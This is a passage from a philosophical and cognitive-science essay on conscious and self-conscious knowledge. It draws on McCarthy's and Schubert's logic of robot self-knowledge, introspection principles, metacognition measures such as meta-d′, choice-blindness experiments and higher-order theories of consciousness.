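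Even if they are right, the uncertainty lasts only a fraction of a second. The robot's conscious knowledge that its battery is low can last an hour and affect many decisions, so it matters little whether that knowledge began a tenth of a second earlier or later. But the argument counts against any theory on which an actor becomes conscious of each fact at one exact moment. Workspace theorists can reply that ignition is that moment, provided they can find ignition where their theory predicts it.

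Minsky found a more practical fault in the theatre image. Joan has to compare two possible futures to choose between them, and it isn't clear how one stage could show both. In this image, the Joan who watches also has most of the intelligence. Minsky thought the workspace improves on this by distributing the work, and that a marketplace where processes exchange information is a good starting point. But he questioned how much minds depend on such a marketplace, and expected a working design to need much more structure.

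### Learning from the action

In all of these models, conscious knowledge helps an actor choose what to do next. Bryson argues that conscious attention mostly helps the actor choose better in future, by using the current task to focus learning. In her view, the actor would often act the same way in the current task without conscious attention, and act faster.

Taking time to think can put an animal at a disadvantage. Male mollies, which are small fish, often mate with Amazon mollies, a related species, although they gain no offspring from it. Bryson cites evidence that males lose less by making this mistake than by avoiding it, because while a male stops to tell the females apart, quicker rivals mate with those of his own species. An animal should therefore hesitate only if it is likely to learn something worth the delay.

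She suggests that an animal quickly picks a candidate action but delays carrying it out. During the delay, its expectations about the action play out in working memory, the small store of information it is currently using, and a better action may emerge. The less certain the animal is, the longer it waits. In a simulation, this rule reproduced the pattern of hesitation that researchers see in groups of animals choosing between items in a series. As in those groups, not every individual showed the pattern.

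The experiment with young and old monkeys fits this account. Hesitating didn't make the young monkeys more accurate at first, but only they noticed when the rewards changed. Bryson also cites an experiment in which rats could learn a touch-screen task only if there was an obstacle in front of the screen. Climbing over the obstacle seems to have slowed them down enough to notice which responses brought a reward.

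These experiments link hesitation to learning more firmly than they link either to consciousness. Bryson says that nobody has yet shown in the laboratory that the period of search corresponds to conscious attention. People can also learn without being able to say what they have learned, as in the experiments with artificial grammars. She claims only that some learning, such as detecting a better strategy during a familiar task, is likely to need conscious attention.

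Conscious knowledge sometimes changes the next action. For example, Pat stops when he realises he is about to pass a shop and needs cigarettes. Bryson's account seems strongest for practised tasks, where the actor already has a good response and can gain mainly by finding out that it is no longer the best. A robot might follow the same policy by studying the actions it is taking and spending longer on events it attends to but can't predict. Bryson notes that it would need this policy only if it had to learn and couldn't learn everything at once.

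### Whether the mechanism must be conscious

People can often give the reasons for a decision and say what they decided, but they have little access to what happened in between. A woman who takes the train because driving would be slower can report that comparison, but she can't observe how her basal ganglia released one action and held back the others. Minsky suggests that when people attribute a decision to free will, they often mean that they have no good theory of what caused it.

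The mechanism cannot depend on the actor observing everything it does. If the robot had to decide consciously how to weigh each reason, it would also have to decide how to make that decision, and so on. McCarthy's robot avoids this regress by leaving its decision process out of what it compares. At some point a rule has to operate without being chosen, just as a person can find one argument more convincing than another without choosing to.

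McCarthy distinguished having choices from being conscious of having them, and thought that being conscious of them needs more structure. A thermostat with a heater and a fan can do two things, but it has no representation of the one it doesn't choose. The delivery robot might store the sentence "I can take the ramp, but I won't". If the lift then stops working, the robot already has an alternative to try. It would have conscious knowledge of its choices, while the procedure that ranked them would remain unconscious.

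### One place, one queue or one outcome

"Central" could mean that all decisions happen in one place. The basal ganglia are a candidate in vertebrates, but Cisek's work suggests that selection may be spread over several regions. The robot Herbert had no central planner. An actor could also decide in different places at different times, as when Joan's alarm at the sound of a car interrupts her thoughts about a meeting.

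A central decision mechanism could also mean that decisions form a single queue. People seem to think through difficult problems one step at a time. But they can walk, talk and look around at once, while few can draw a circle with one hand and a square with the other. Minsky suggests that tasks interfere when they need the same mental resources. Walking and talking use largely separate systems, whereas both drawings need the same one. Complicated planning would then be serial because the brain has few copies of the machinery for it. Perhaps it has so few because that machinery evolved recently. Decisions would form several queues of different lengths, and actions that don't conflict wouldn't need to queue.

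Every actor with a body needs a single outcome wherever its actions are incompatible. The robot's wheels can't turn left and right at once, and Joan can't sprint and retreat at once. The definition requires a decision mechanism to be "central" only in this weak sense. A slug, Herbert and a person all have such a mechanism, so having one is no evidence of conscious knowledge. The evidence has to come from what can influence the outcome, especially whether the actor can combine one piece of information with others before it acts.

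This leaves some actors difficult to classify. Suppose a robot has one planner for its wheels and another for its arm, with a rule that the wheels wait while the arm is holding a glass. If both planners can read "the battery is low" and reason with it, the robot has conscious knowledge of its battery, although there is no single place where it decides. If only the wheels' planner can read it, the robot may drive to the charger and explain why, while its arm starts a long job that will use up the remaining power. It may then be more accurate to say which part of the robot can use the information as a reason than to give one answer for the whole robot.

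## Self-conscious knowledge: knowing what one knows, sees and intends

If a planner has a record of the robot's own beliefs and plans, it can reason about them much as it reasons about lifts and sockets. In his review of Penrose's book, McCarthy listed the records he thought a robot would need.

### What a robot would need to observe

One item is a journal of physical and intellectual events, so that the robot can look up what it used to believe, observe and do. Young children have trouble recalling their past beliefs. McCarthy's 2004 slides mention a child who opens a candy box and finds crayons. A five-year-old can say that he used to think the box contained candy and that the next child will think so too, but a three-year-old can't. A robot could easily recall its earlier belief if it wrote "at 10:04 I believed that the box contained candy" and kept the entry after correcting the belief.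 If it overwrote the belief, it could not work out later why it had promised somebody candy.

The robot should also be able to observe its intentions. If it intends to take the ramp, it can infer that the queue at the lift doesn't matter and stop thinking about it. Intentions also support predictions. In his notes of 2004, McCarthy wrote, in lightly tidied notation:

¬Ab17(Pat, x, s) ∧ Intends(Pat, Does(Pat, x), s) → ∃s′ > s Occurs(Does(Pat, x), s′)

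If Pat intends in situation s to do x, he does x in some later situation, unless something makes the case abnormal (labelled Ab17), such as Pat changing his mind. A robot that intends to deliver a parcel to someone on the third floor can apply this rule to itself and tell them that the parcel is coming. Schubert (2005), in *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness*, suggests a more cautious rule that a robot might believe about itself, that it does what it intends more often than not.

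McCarthy didn't want to treat intentions as just another sort of goal. If he intends to drive through Pensacola, he will think about visiting his colleague Pat Hayes on the way, whereas merely wanting to be healthy, wealthy and wise doesn't bring any particular stop to mind. He also thought an agent might observe that some of its wants are incompatible. For example, a robot that wants to deliver every parcel by noon and to stay out of busy corridors can deliberately give up one of these aims only if it notices the conflict.

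A record of where each belief came from lets the robot answer "Why do I believe this?" McCarthy also wanted it to answer "Why don't I believe this?", which is harder because a belief the robot never formed has no record. The robot may have lacked evidence, found some and rejected it, or never considered the question. It would need to search its journal to find out which.

The last item on the list is what the robot can achieve and which actions it can choose among. McCarthy held that free will consists of understanding and reasoning about one's own choices. But even a program with complete access to its own code can't foresee everything it will do. According to McCarthy, a program can simulate itself for any given number of steps, but it can't in general find out whether it will ever stop. It also can't always find out in fewer than n steps whether it will stop within n steps.

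To see why, suppose a robot had a routine that always predicted correctly, in slightly fewer than 1,000 steps, whether the robot would stop within 1,000 steps. An engineer could make the robot run the routine and then do the opposite, stopping at once if the routine predicted that it would continue and continuing past 1,000 steps if the routine predicted that it would stop. The prediction would be wrong either way, so no such routine is possible.

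### Learning from what one has not noticed

The first of McCarthy's low-battery formulas lets a machine infer that its battery is not low when there is no warning. This is why McCarthy preferred conditional sentences such as "If my battery were low, I would be aware of it" to "I am aware that I am aware". If the robot already has the sentence "the battery is low", adding "I am aware that the battery is low" doesn't give the planner another way to get the battery charged.

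The formulas distinguish only between always noticing and not always noticing, but a robot would do better to know how often it notices. Suppose the battery is low on 10% of mornings and the sensor never gives a false alarm. If the sensor detects 90% of low batteries, there is about a 1% chance that the battery is low on a morning without a warning. If the sensor detects half of them, the chance is about 5%. If someone has disconnected the sensor, the chance is still 10%, so the robot learns nothing from the lack of a warning.

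Schubert gives a fuller example of such reasoning. A robot's owner comes home and asks whether anyone phoned. The robot could answer "no" whenever it finds no record of a call, but Schubert considers this extremely hazardous, because the robot may have been out of earshot. Instead, it should reason from its beliefs that it hears the phone ring if it is conscious and nearby, and that it remembers such events for at least several days. Its records show that it was conscious and nearby the whole time, and it doesn't remember a call, so it can conclude that nobody phoned.

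If the owner then finds a missed call, at least one of these premises must be false. Because the robot reasoned from premises instead of simply answering "no", it can check whether, for example, its record of where it was is wrong.

### Knowing that one does not know

Both arguments need a premise about something missing, such as "I am not aware of a low battery" or "I don't remember a call". The robot can't find this premise by looking up the missing sentence. The same problem arises when the robot wants to call Mike and has to conclude that it doesn't know his number.

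Even writing "I don't know Mike's telephone number" in logic requires some care. McCarthy considers the obvious version, ¬Knows(I, Telephone(Mike)). Suppose Mike's number is 321-7580. Ordinary logic allows anyone to replace an expression with another that refers to the same thing, which gives ¬Knows(I, "321-7580"). But the robot may know that string of digits perfectly well. What it doesn't know is that they are Mike's number. McCarthy's solution is to use a separate symbol for the concept of Mike's telephone number, which he forms by doubling the first letters:

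¬Knows(I, TTelephone(MMike))

The concept of Mike's number is a different object from the number itself, so replacing one with the other is no longer allowed.

Schubert points out a related problem with saying that one does know a number. For a robot to know Bill's number, there must be some x such that the robot knows that Bill's number is x, and Schubert requires x to be an actual sequence of digits. Otherwise x could be "the easiest phone number", and a robot that had heard only that Bill has the easiest phone number would count as knowing it, even though it couldn't call him. Similarly, someone who answers "What is 123 + 321?" with "123 + 321" has said something true but has not solved the problem.

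Once the robot can express the sentence, it still has to infer it. If Mike's number is in memory, the robot can easily deduce that it knows the number. According to McCarthy, it is much harder for the robot to infer that it doesn't know the number and can't work it out. In ordinary logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, so if the robot's memory contained one, "Mike's number is 321-7580" would follow from it. Proving that a sentence does not follow from the memory would therefore also prove that the memory is consistent. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

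McCarthy avoids this problem by having the robot draw a weaker conclusion, based on another idea of Gödel's. In 1940, Gödel published a proof that if the usual axioms of set theory are consistent, they stay consistent when one adds the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. Mathematicians call this relative consistency. The robot can similarly conclude that if its memory is consistent, Mike's number doesn't follow from it.

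To see how such an argument could work, suppose the robot knows only that Mike works on the third floor, that he has a telephone, and that Mary's number is 321-7000. In any situation where all three sentences are true, changing Mike's number would leave them true, because none of them depends on it. So if the three sentences can be true together, they can be true whatever Mike's number is, and the robot can't deduce his number from them.

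If someone tells the robot that Mike and Mary share a telephone, this argument no longer works. Changing Mike's number would mean changing Mary's too, which would make the sentence about her number false. This is the right result, since the robot can now deduce that Mike's number is 321-7000. McCarthy expected that the cases of most interest to AI wouldn't need the complications of Gödel's own proof.

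Schubert prefers a simpler method. In a model he developed with Aaron Kaplan, a robot has a routine called ASK, which can do a lot of computation to answer a question but must finish within limits. To find out whether it knows something, the robot runs ASK. If the answer is yes, it concludes that it knows, and if no, that it doesn't. Most people have never memorised the sentence "Copenhagen is north of Rome", but they can quickly work out that it's true, so it counts as something they already believe. Whether 4567 is prime doesn't count, because working it out takes too much effort.

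Relative consistency can show that the robot will never deduce Mike's number from the information it has, however long it thinks, whereas ASK shows only that the number isn't readily available. That is often enough to decide whether to look the number up, but the robot may sometimes look up something it could have worked out with another minute's thought.

### Two introspection principles

In epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, Kp means that the actor knows that p. Logicians often discuss two principles about knowing what one knows:

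- Positive introspection: Kp → KKp. If the actor knows that p, it knows that it knows that p.
- Negative introspection: ¬Kp → K¬Kp. If the actor doesn't know that p, it knows that it doesn't know that p.

A robot with Schubert's ASK routine would seem to satisfy both positive and negative introspection, because it can ask itself about p and note the answer. But in epistemic logic, knowing something requires more than holding it as information, since nobody can know something false. This makes negative introspection implausible. Suppose the robot believes the lift is working, but the lift broke down ten minutes ago. The robot doesn't know that the lift is working, because that is false. But it thinks it knows, so it doesn't know that it doesn't. Jaakko Hintikka, whose *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) founded modern epistemic logic, accepted positive introspection but rejected negative introspection.

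Timothy Williamson argued against positive introspection too, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). His character Mr Magoo is looking at a distant tree, which is in fact 666 inches tall. Magoo can't judge its height to the nearest inch, and he knows this about himself. Suppose he can see that the tree is much taller than 100 inches. Then:

1. Magoo knows that the tree is not 100 inches tall.
2. By positive introspection, he knows that he knows this.
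3. He also knows that if the tree were 101 inches tall, he wouldn't know that it was not 100 inches tall, because his eyesight isn't good enough.
4. From these he can deduce that the tree is not 101 inches tall, so he now knows this as well.

Magoo can repeat the argument for 102 inches, 103 inches and so on. Eventually he knows that the tree is not 666 inches tall. But it is 666 inches tall, and nobody can know something false, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. Williamson concludes that the wrong assumption is positive introspection, so Magoo can know something about the tree without being in a position to know that he knows it.

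Jérôme Dokic and Paul Égré proposed keeping a form of the principle by distinguishing what Magoo knows by sight from what he knows by reflection. His poor eyesight limits only what he knows by sight. In step 4 he learns by reasoning that the tree is not 101 inches tall, so he can't use the limits of his eyesight to take the next step. Their reply works if reflection is free of the kind of error that affects vision. Williamson would deny this, since he thinks people can also be slightly wrong about their own states.

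For a robot, "knowing that one knows" might mean knowing what its memory contains, or knowing that what it contains is accurate enough to count as knowledge. The robot may be able to tell with certainty that its memory contains the sentence "the voltage is 12.0". But the accuracy of that sentence depends on the sensor, which the robot can't check by reading its memory.

### Measuring how well people know what they know

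Psychologists study a practical version of this question by asking people how confident they are in their answers. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 100 questions and get 75 right. After each answer, they say whether they are confident.

| | Confident when right | Confident when wrong | Accuracy of confident answers | Accuracy of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 92% | 43% |
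| Ben | 45 of 75 | 15 of 25 | 75% | 75% |

Ana and Ben know the same amount about the subject and are confident about equally often, but only Ana's confidence helps predict whether she is right. If she looks up the 35 answers she isn't confident about, she will correct 20 errors and finish with 95 right. If Ben looks up his 40 uncertain answers, he will correct 10 errors, as many as he could expect to correct by looking up 40 answers at random.

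Comparing people in this way is unfair when some find the questions harder than others do. Suppose each question is whether a faint letter was an X or an O. As in the blindsight example, the evidence varies randomly from trial to trial, but here an X tends to produce positive evidence and an O negative evidence. A person says "X" if the evidence is above zero and "O" otherwise, and feels confident if the evidence is far enough from zero. d′ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence produced by an X and by an O. Someone who gets 75% right and doesn't favour either letter has a d′ of about 1.3.

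An ideal observer whose confidence depends on exactly the same evidence as her answers will be confident on some of her errors, because a faint letter sometimes produces strong evidence for the wrong answer. With a d′ of 1.3, if she is confident on 80% of her correct answers, she will also be confident on about 55% of her errors. If clearer letters raise her accuracy to 90% and she keeps the same standard for confidence, she will be confident on about 89% of her correct answers and 44% of her errors, so she will seem to have become better at judging herself although only the letters have changed.

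In 2012, Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a measure, meta-d′, that corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to show the same relation between confidence and accuracy as the person being tested. If the person's meta-d′ equals her d′, her confidence reflects all the evidence behind her answers. If it is lower, as in Ben's case, where it is zero, some of that evidence is not reaching her confidence.

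Ana's meta-d′ would be about 2.7, twice her d′. This would suggest that she knows more about whether she was right than the evidence behind her answers could support. She might have gone on thinking about the letter after she answered, or noticed that she had pressed the wrong key. The model may also be a bad fit for her task. In a quiz about capital cities, for example, people often either remember the answer or guess, and they can easily tell which they did.

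Meta-d′ doesn't fully remove the effect of task difficulty either. Dobromir Rahnev compared 17 measures of metacognition in 2025 and found none perfect. Many still depended strongly on how well people did the task.

A high meta-d′ shows that a person's confidence is informative, but it doesn't show that she has observed anything about her own knowledge. Ana could be confident when the letter looks sharp, which is a fact about the screen, or when she answers quickly, which someone watching her could measure. The same problem affects experiments in which animals can decline a difficult test. An actor that uses such cues may still form the conscious thought "I probably got that wrong", which would be self-conscious knowledge reached by inference.

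### Do people observe their attitudes or infer them?

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often infer the causes of their own behaviour even when they seem to be observing them directly. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected them when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices using general ideas about what makes a person choose something, much as a stranger would.

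In one of the examples in McCarthy's notes, a man is aware that his dislike of somebody is influencing him to reject that person's proposal unfairly. The man may well be aware of his dislike and of his decision. But if Nisbett and Wilson are right, he probably only infers that the dislike caused the decision, and he could be wrong.

Their argument is mainly about causes, however. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to and what they are currently sensing, and that they know more than observers do about their own emotions and plans. A shopper who said that the last pair felt softest may have correctly reported how it felt without knowing that its position made it feel that way. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report what is in their short-term memory while they are doing a task, but that reports become less reliable when experimenters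 ask for explanations afterwards.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found that people can also be wrong about what they chose. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, they then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

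People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. Including those who said afterwards that they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26%. The others usually explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers called this choice blindness. They found no clear differences in emotion, detail or certainty between these explanations and explanations of real choices.

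They also described the trick to participants as a hypothetical experiment. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a swap. These people believed a false sentence of the kind McCarthy thought most useful: "If someone swapped my choice, I would be aware of it." Someone who relied on it could notice no swap and, by correct reasoning, wrongly conclude that there had been none. A robot with a journal could avoid this mistake by comparing the photograph in its hand with its record of the choice.

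Choice blindness doesn't show that people had no access to their preferences when they chose. They may have known that they preferred the face on the left and then forgotten what it looked like. Many of the preferences were probably also weak. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the procedure, but for some choices they guided participants through a detailed description of how they had chosen. Participants detected 80% of the swaps in those choices. The researchers concluded that people can gain access to their decision processes with the right method. But the interviews may also have helped people remember the faces, which would be enough for them to notice a swap.

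The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that people understand their own minds with the same system they use to understand other people's. This system receives whatever the brain broadcasts widely, which he thinks is sensory material such as sights, sounds, feelings, mental images and inner speech. People can therefore recognise their own sensations fairly directly. But beliefs, decisions and intentions aren't sensory, so people always have to infer them from other evidence, even when they do so too quickly to notice.

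A woman might hear herself say in inner speech, "I'll take the train." On Carruthers's account, these words are a sensory event, and she interprets them as a decision. The interpretation is usually right, but she could have been trying out the idea or remembering what somebody else said.

Carruthers supports his account with cases in which people seem to misinterpret themselves. Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Researchers showed one such patient the word "walk" so that only the right half of his brain received it, and he got up to leave. When they asked why, he said he was going to get a Coke. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, had not received the word, but the answer seems to have come to him as naturally as a true one.

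Suppose the battery robot can watch its own wheels but can't read its planner's list of intentions. When the charger circuit turns the wheels, the robot might conclude "I must have decided to charge". This guess would be sensible, but wrong in the same way as the patient's answer. If the robot could read the list, it would find no such intention and could look for another cause.

The candy box experiment also seems to support Carruthers. Three-year-olds who have found something other than candy in the box often say that they expected it, and they are wrong about as often when asked what another child will think. If children could observe their own beliefs, we might expect them to understand themselves earlier than they understand others. But the children are asked what they used to believe, and a child could have direct access to her present beliefs without keeping a record of the ones she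 has given up.

Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed instead that people have a separate mechanism for detecting their own beliefs. It takes a belief such as "the lift is broken" and produces the new belief "I believe that the lift is broken". This would be simple to build and is close to what McCarthy wanted for robots. On this view, people still use inference to explain their actions, so errors like those of the shoppers and the split-brain patient aren't surprising. Carruthers replies that anyone who proposes two methods has to explain why people can't tell which one they are using. The split-brain patient, for example, didn't seem to notice that he was guessing.

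Some evidence for direct access comes from the psychologist Russell Hurlburt, who gives people a beeper and asks them to write down what was in their mind just before it sounded. Some report a definite thought with no words or images. A woman in a shop, for example, might report wondering whether a microwave would fit on her shelf, without saying this to herself or picturing it. If she really had no words or images, she can't have inferred the thought from them. Carruthers answers that she might have inferred it from where she was and what she was looking at. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need cases in which people correctly report a thought that neither their surroundings nor their behaviour could have suggested.

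Carruthers's thesis is about human brains, and engineers don't have to build robots that way. But access alone doesn't make a robot's account of itself accurate. Kaplan built a small demonstration of self-awareness using EPILOG, a reasoning program. When a user asked what it could do, the program answered that it could converse with people and help them solve transportation problems. Schubert admits that the second claim was false. The researchers had put that sentence into the program's memory. The program could read and reason with it as easily as with any other sentence, but nothing connected it to what the program could do.

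### Bodies and selves

Recognising one's own body is a different ability from knowing one's own mind. A robot could recognise itself in a mirror by raising its arm and checking whether the arm in the mirror rises at the same time, without needing any information about what it believes or intends. Conversely, some people with severe face blindness have trouble recognising themselves in a mirror but can still say what they are thinking.

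The two abilities may still be related in people. In *The roots of self-awareness*, Anderson and Perlis argue that the sense of one's own body supports and structures self-awareness more generally. Even if human self-awareness depends on a body, an email-sorting program without one could keep a journal of its past beliefs and notice that it doesn't know an address.

Having a concept of oneself is different again. Suppose every robot in a building receives the message "Robot 7 has a faulty battery sensor". Robot 7 can store the message, pass it on and answer questions about it. But if it doesn't know that it is Robot 7, it will go on trusting its own sensor. The philosopher John Perry described a similar mistake of his own in 1979. He followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag. He knew that someone was spilling sugar, but he stopped to fix his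 own bag only when he realised "I am the one making the mess".

McCarthy wanted to represent this difference in logic by using separate contexts. Engineers can talk about what the car AutoCar1 knows in an outer context, while the car can use "I" in its own inner context. Something has to connect the two contexts so that a fact about AutoCar1 can become a fact about "I". Anderson and Perlis think that a symbol represents the self only if it also affects motivation in the right way. On this view, believing "I have a faulty sensor" should tend to make a robot do something about its sensor.

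An actor may have self-conscious knowledge with very little concept of itself. McCarthy noted that an agent can represent its hunger as Holds(Hungry, s), with no symbol for who is hungry, as long as every sentence in that context is about the agent. It needs to write Hungry(I) only when it wants to compare its hunger with someone else's. A robot that works alone could store "a low battery would go unnoticed" and check its battery every hour. It would need the word "I" once it shared the building with other robots whose sensors worked.

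## Whether conscious knowledge requires self-conscious knowledge

Suppose the battery robot can plan around a low battery but has nothing in its memory about its own knowledge. By the test of observability, it has conscious knowledge of its battery but no self-conscious knowledge. Higher-order theorists seem to rule this robot out, because they hold that a state is conscious only if the actor represents itself as being in it. If they are right, and if such a representation is always self-conscious knowledge, then conscious and self-conscious knowledge are the same kind of knowledge.

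In *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2026), the philosopher David Rosenthal summarises a theory he has defended since 1986. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a person is in no way aware of being in a mental state, that state is not conscious.
2. Being aware of a state means representing oneself as being in it.
3. So every conscious state comes with a higher-order representation, meaning a representation of that state.

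A man with a conscious pain in his knee therefore has two mental states, the pain and a thought such as "I am in pain".

Philosophers usually put the first premise the other way around and call it the transitivity principle: a state is conscious only if one is aware, or conscious, of being in it. The principle uses the word "conscious" twice, but it isn't circular. It explains conscious states in terms of a person being conscious of something, and we can understand what it is for someone to be conscious of a bus without a theory of conscious states. Rosenthal regards the principle as a commonsense statement of what a theory of consciousness has to explain.

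### Conscious of a state, or conscious with it

The philosopher Fred Dretske rejected the first premise. In *Conscious Experience* (1993), he argued that a conscious state is one we are conscious with, not one we are conscious of. When a woman sees a bus, her visual experience makes her conscious of the bus. For Dretske, this makes the experience conscious even if she is not at all aware of having it. In *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?*, he adds that when you see beer in the fridge, you learn a fact about the fridge but not that you see it.

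He also argued from differences that people fail to notice. Suppose the woman looks at two photographs of a bookshelf that are identical except that a red book is missing from the second. She looks long enough to see every book but notices no difference. Her two experiences presumably differ, since only one includes a red book. If so, a person can have two different conscious experiences without being aware that they differ.

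A higher-order theorist can answer that she is aware of both experiences but not aware that they differ. The first premise requires only that she be aware of each state in some way. This reply seems right for each experience as a whole, but it is less convincing for the part of her experience that concerns the red book. If she is in no way aware of that part, the first premise implies that it isn't conscious, whereas Dretske would say that she consciously saw the book.

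Dretske's alternative has difficulty with blindsight. When the blindsight patient D.B. guesses that there is an X in his blind field, a state of his visual system has given him information about the X. If getting that information is enough to make him conscious of the X, the state counts as conscious. If he must consciously see the X, Dretske is using the notion he set out to explain. Dretske could avoid this dilemma by requiring the information to be available for reasoning and choice, but that would bring his account close to McCarthy's criterion.

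The first premise may therefore be true of one familiar use of "conscious state", but nothing follows from that about conscious knowledge. The sentence "the battery is low" can help the robot find a socket even if nothing in the robot represents the robot as having that sentence.

### Whether the awareness has to be a thought

The second premise leaves open what sort of representation the actor needs. David Armstrong thought that people perceive their own mental states. Rosenthal objects that this is little more than a metaphor, since people have no sense that perceives them. Carruthers once proposed that being disposed to have a thought about one's state is enough, and Dienes and Perner adopted this version. Rosenthal finds it unclear how such a disposition could make anyone aware of anything. He prefers actual thoughts, partly because they can specify in great detail how a person is aware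 of her experience.

However, thoughts seem to require concepts. To think "I am in pain", an actor apparently needs concepts of pain and of itself. Newborn babies and mice may have neither concept, but most people believe they can feel pain. If they do have conscious pains without these concepts, the theory is false.

Rosenthal replies to the worry that his theory is too intellectual by pointing out that higher-order thoughts are rarely conscious, so the theory doesn't require a baby to reflect consciously on its pain. But unconscious thoughts need concepts too, so he must also hold that these concepts can be very simple. A mouse might have a thought like "hurting, here" without any general idea of minds. A defender of the theory would then have to explain why this is a thought about the mouse's pain and not just a representation of damage to its paw.

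Some evidence suggests that children monitor their own knowledge well before they can talk about it. Dehaene and colleagues describe an experiment in which one-and-a-half-year-olds pointed to the box where they thought a toy was hidden. The children searched longer when they had chosen correctly, and when they could ask a parent for help, they did so mainly on trials where they were likely to be wrong. These results make it more plausible that toddlers have simple higher-order thoughts, but they aren't evidence about newborns. Even the toddlers may have responded to a feeling of difficulty without representing it as a fact about what they knew.

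### Thoughts about states that do not exist

In 2011, Block raised an objection that would apply even to actors with all the right concepts. On Rosenthal's theory, the higher-order thought determines how a person's mental life seems to her. Suppose a woman thinks "I am seeing red" but has no perception of red, conscious or unconscious. She has the same thought as someone who sees red, so it should seem to her that she sees red. She should therefore have a conscious experience.

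But it is hard to say which of her states is conscious. Her perception of red can't be, because it doesn't exist. Her thought isn't either, because she isn't aware of having it. She would have a conscious experience without being in any state that meets the condition in the transitivity principle. Rosenthal would have to give up either the principle or the claim that the thought determines how things seem.

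Rosenthal answers that his theory doesn't predict that such thoughts ever occur, and that he could simply stipulate that they don't. This would make the theory consistent, but it wouldn't explain why the thought can't occur without the perception, given that he takes the two to be separate states.

Rosenthal's other reply is better. He says consciousness is how our mental lives appear to us, and appearances can be wrong. In change blindness, people fail to notice an obvious change in something they are looking at. Rosenthal cites evidence that the visual system can register the new feature while the person is still aware of seeing the old one. Being aware of a state that doesn't exist would be an extreme case of the same error.

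Dretske would describe change blindness differently. On his view, a woman looking at a car that has turned from red to blue may consciously see blue without noticing that the colour has changed. An experimenter could ask her what colour the car is now. If she said "red", this would favour Rosenthal's view, although she might be answering from memory.

Block's objection applies to what he calls ambitious theories. According to a review of *The Consciousness Paradox* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, ambitious higher-order theories try to explain what it is like to have an experience, whereas modest ones explain only some other kind of consciousness. Conscious knowledge raises a simpler issue, because the actor must at least have the information. If something in the robot recorded "I have the information that my battery is low" but the planner did not have that information, the planner could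 not use it to plan.

### An unconscious thought about a conscious state

Even if Rosenthal is right, conscious and self-conscious knowledge remain distinct. He posits higher-order thoughts because they would explain why some mental states are conscious, and he doesn't claim to find them by introspection. The man with the painful knee is usually unaware of his thought "I am in pain". Self-conscious knowledge is conscious knowledge about one's own conscious contents, so an unconscious thought doesn't qualify, even if it is about one's own pain.

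An engineer could build a robot in which a monitor lists the sentences that the planner is using, but the planner can't read the list. When the planner receives "the battery is low", the monitor adds "I have the information that the battery is low". A higher-order theorist might say that this entry makes the robot's state conscious. But the planner can't use the entry to tell a caretaker what the robot knows, or to check whether the robot learned about the battery before it promised a delivery. If the engineer lets the planner read the list, the robot gains self-conscious knowledge. On Rosenthal's theory, a person's higher-order thought becomes conscious when a further thought makes her aware of it.

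The theory gives a reason to think that conscious and self-conscious knowledge can't be the same. If every conscious state required a conscious thought about it, a single pain would require an endless series of thoughts, as with the robot that automatically observed its own knowledge. Nobody has infinitely many thoughts at once. So every person with conscious states must have at least one that she has no conscious thought about, provided that each thought is separate from the state it is about and that thoughts don't refer to each other in a circle.

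Uriah Kriegel's version of the theory comes closer to implying that conscious knowledge requires self-conscious knowledge. He holds that the awareness of a conscious state is part of that state. If the whole state is conscious, the awareness presumably is too, without an endless series of further thoughts to make it so. Every conscious state would then involve some conscious awareness of itself. Whether this awareness is self-conscious knowledge depends on whether the actor can use it as a reason. Rosenthal doubts that much follows from putting the awareness inside the state, since the state would still have two distinct parts.

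### Global availability and self-monitoring

Dehaene and colleagues avoid this dispute by dividing consciousness by function. They use a car's fuel light to illustrate unconscious processing (C0), global availability (C1) and self-monitoring (C2). In an ordinary car, the light is an isolated signal (C0), and the car drives past petrol stations even if they are on its navigation map. With C1, the navigation program and the rest of the car would receive the information and could work on the problem together. With C2, the car would also keep a record of its own abilities, which might show that it has a map of petrol stations and how likely each of its programs is to succeed.

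"What is consciousness, and could machines have it?" calls C1 (the global availability of information) and C2 (self-monitoring) "orthogonal" dimensions and argues that each can occur without the other. A false memory is an example of C1 without adequate C2, because a person recalls something without accurately judging how far to trust it. The paper suggests that global availability causes some of this overconfidence. Unconscious processes can handle many possibilities and their probabilities, but only one sample becomes globally available. If a robot's camera program gave a 60% chance that an object was a chair and a 40% chance that it was a box, the planner might receive only "chair".

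C2 is not the same as the awareness in Rosenthal's theory. Rosenthal argues that people can be aware of a mental state without being able to assess it, and can monitor states they are wholly unaware of. His example is a person who stops thinking about a problem and later has the solution suddenly come to mind. He infers that unconscious thinking led to the solution and that something monitored its steps for relevance. The example is not decisive, because the person may instead have forgotten an unhelpful approach and seen the problem afresh. But if the distinction is right, experiments on confidence and error detection test his theory only indirectly.

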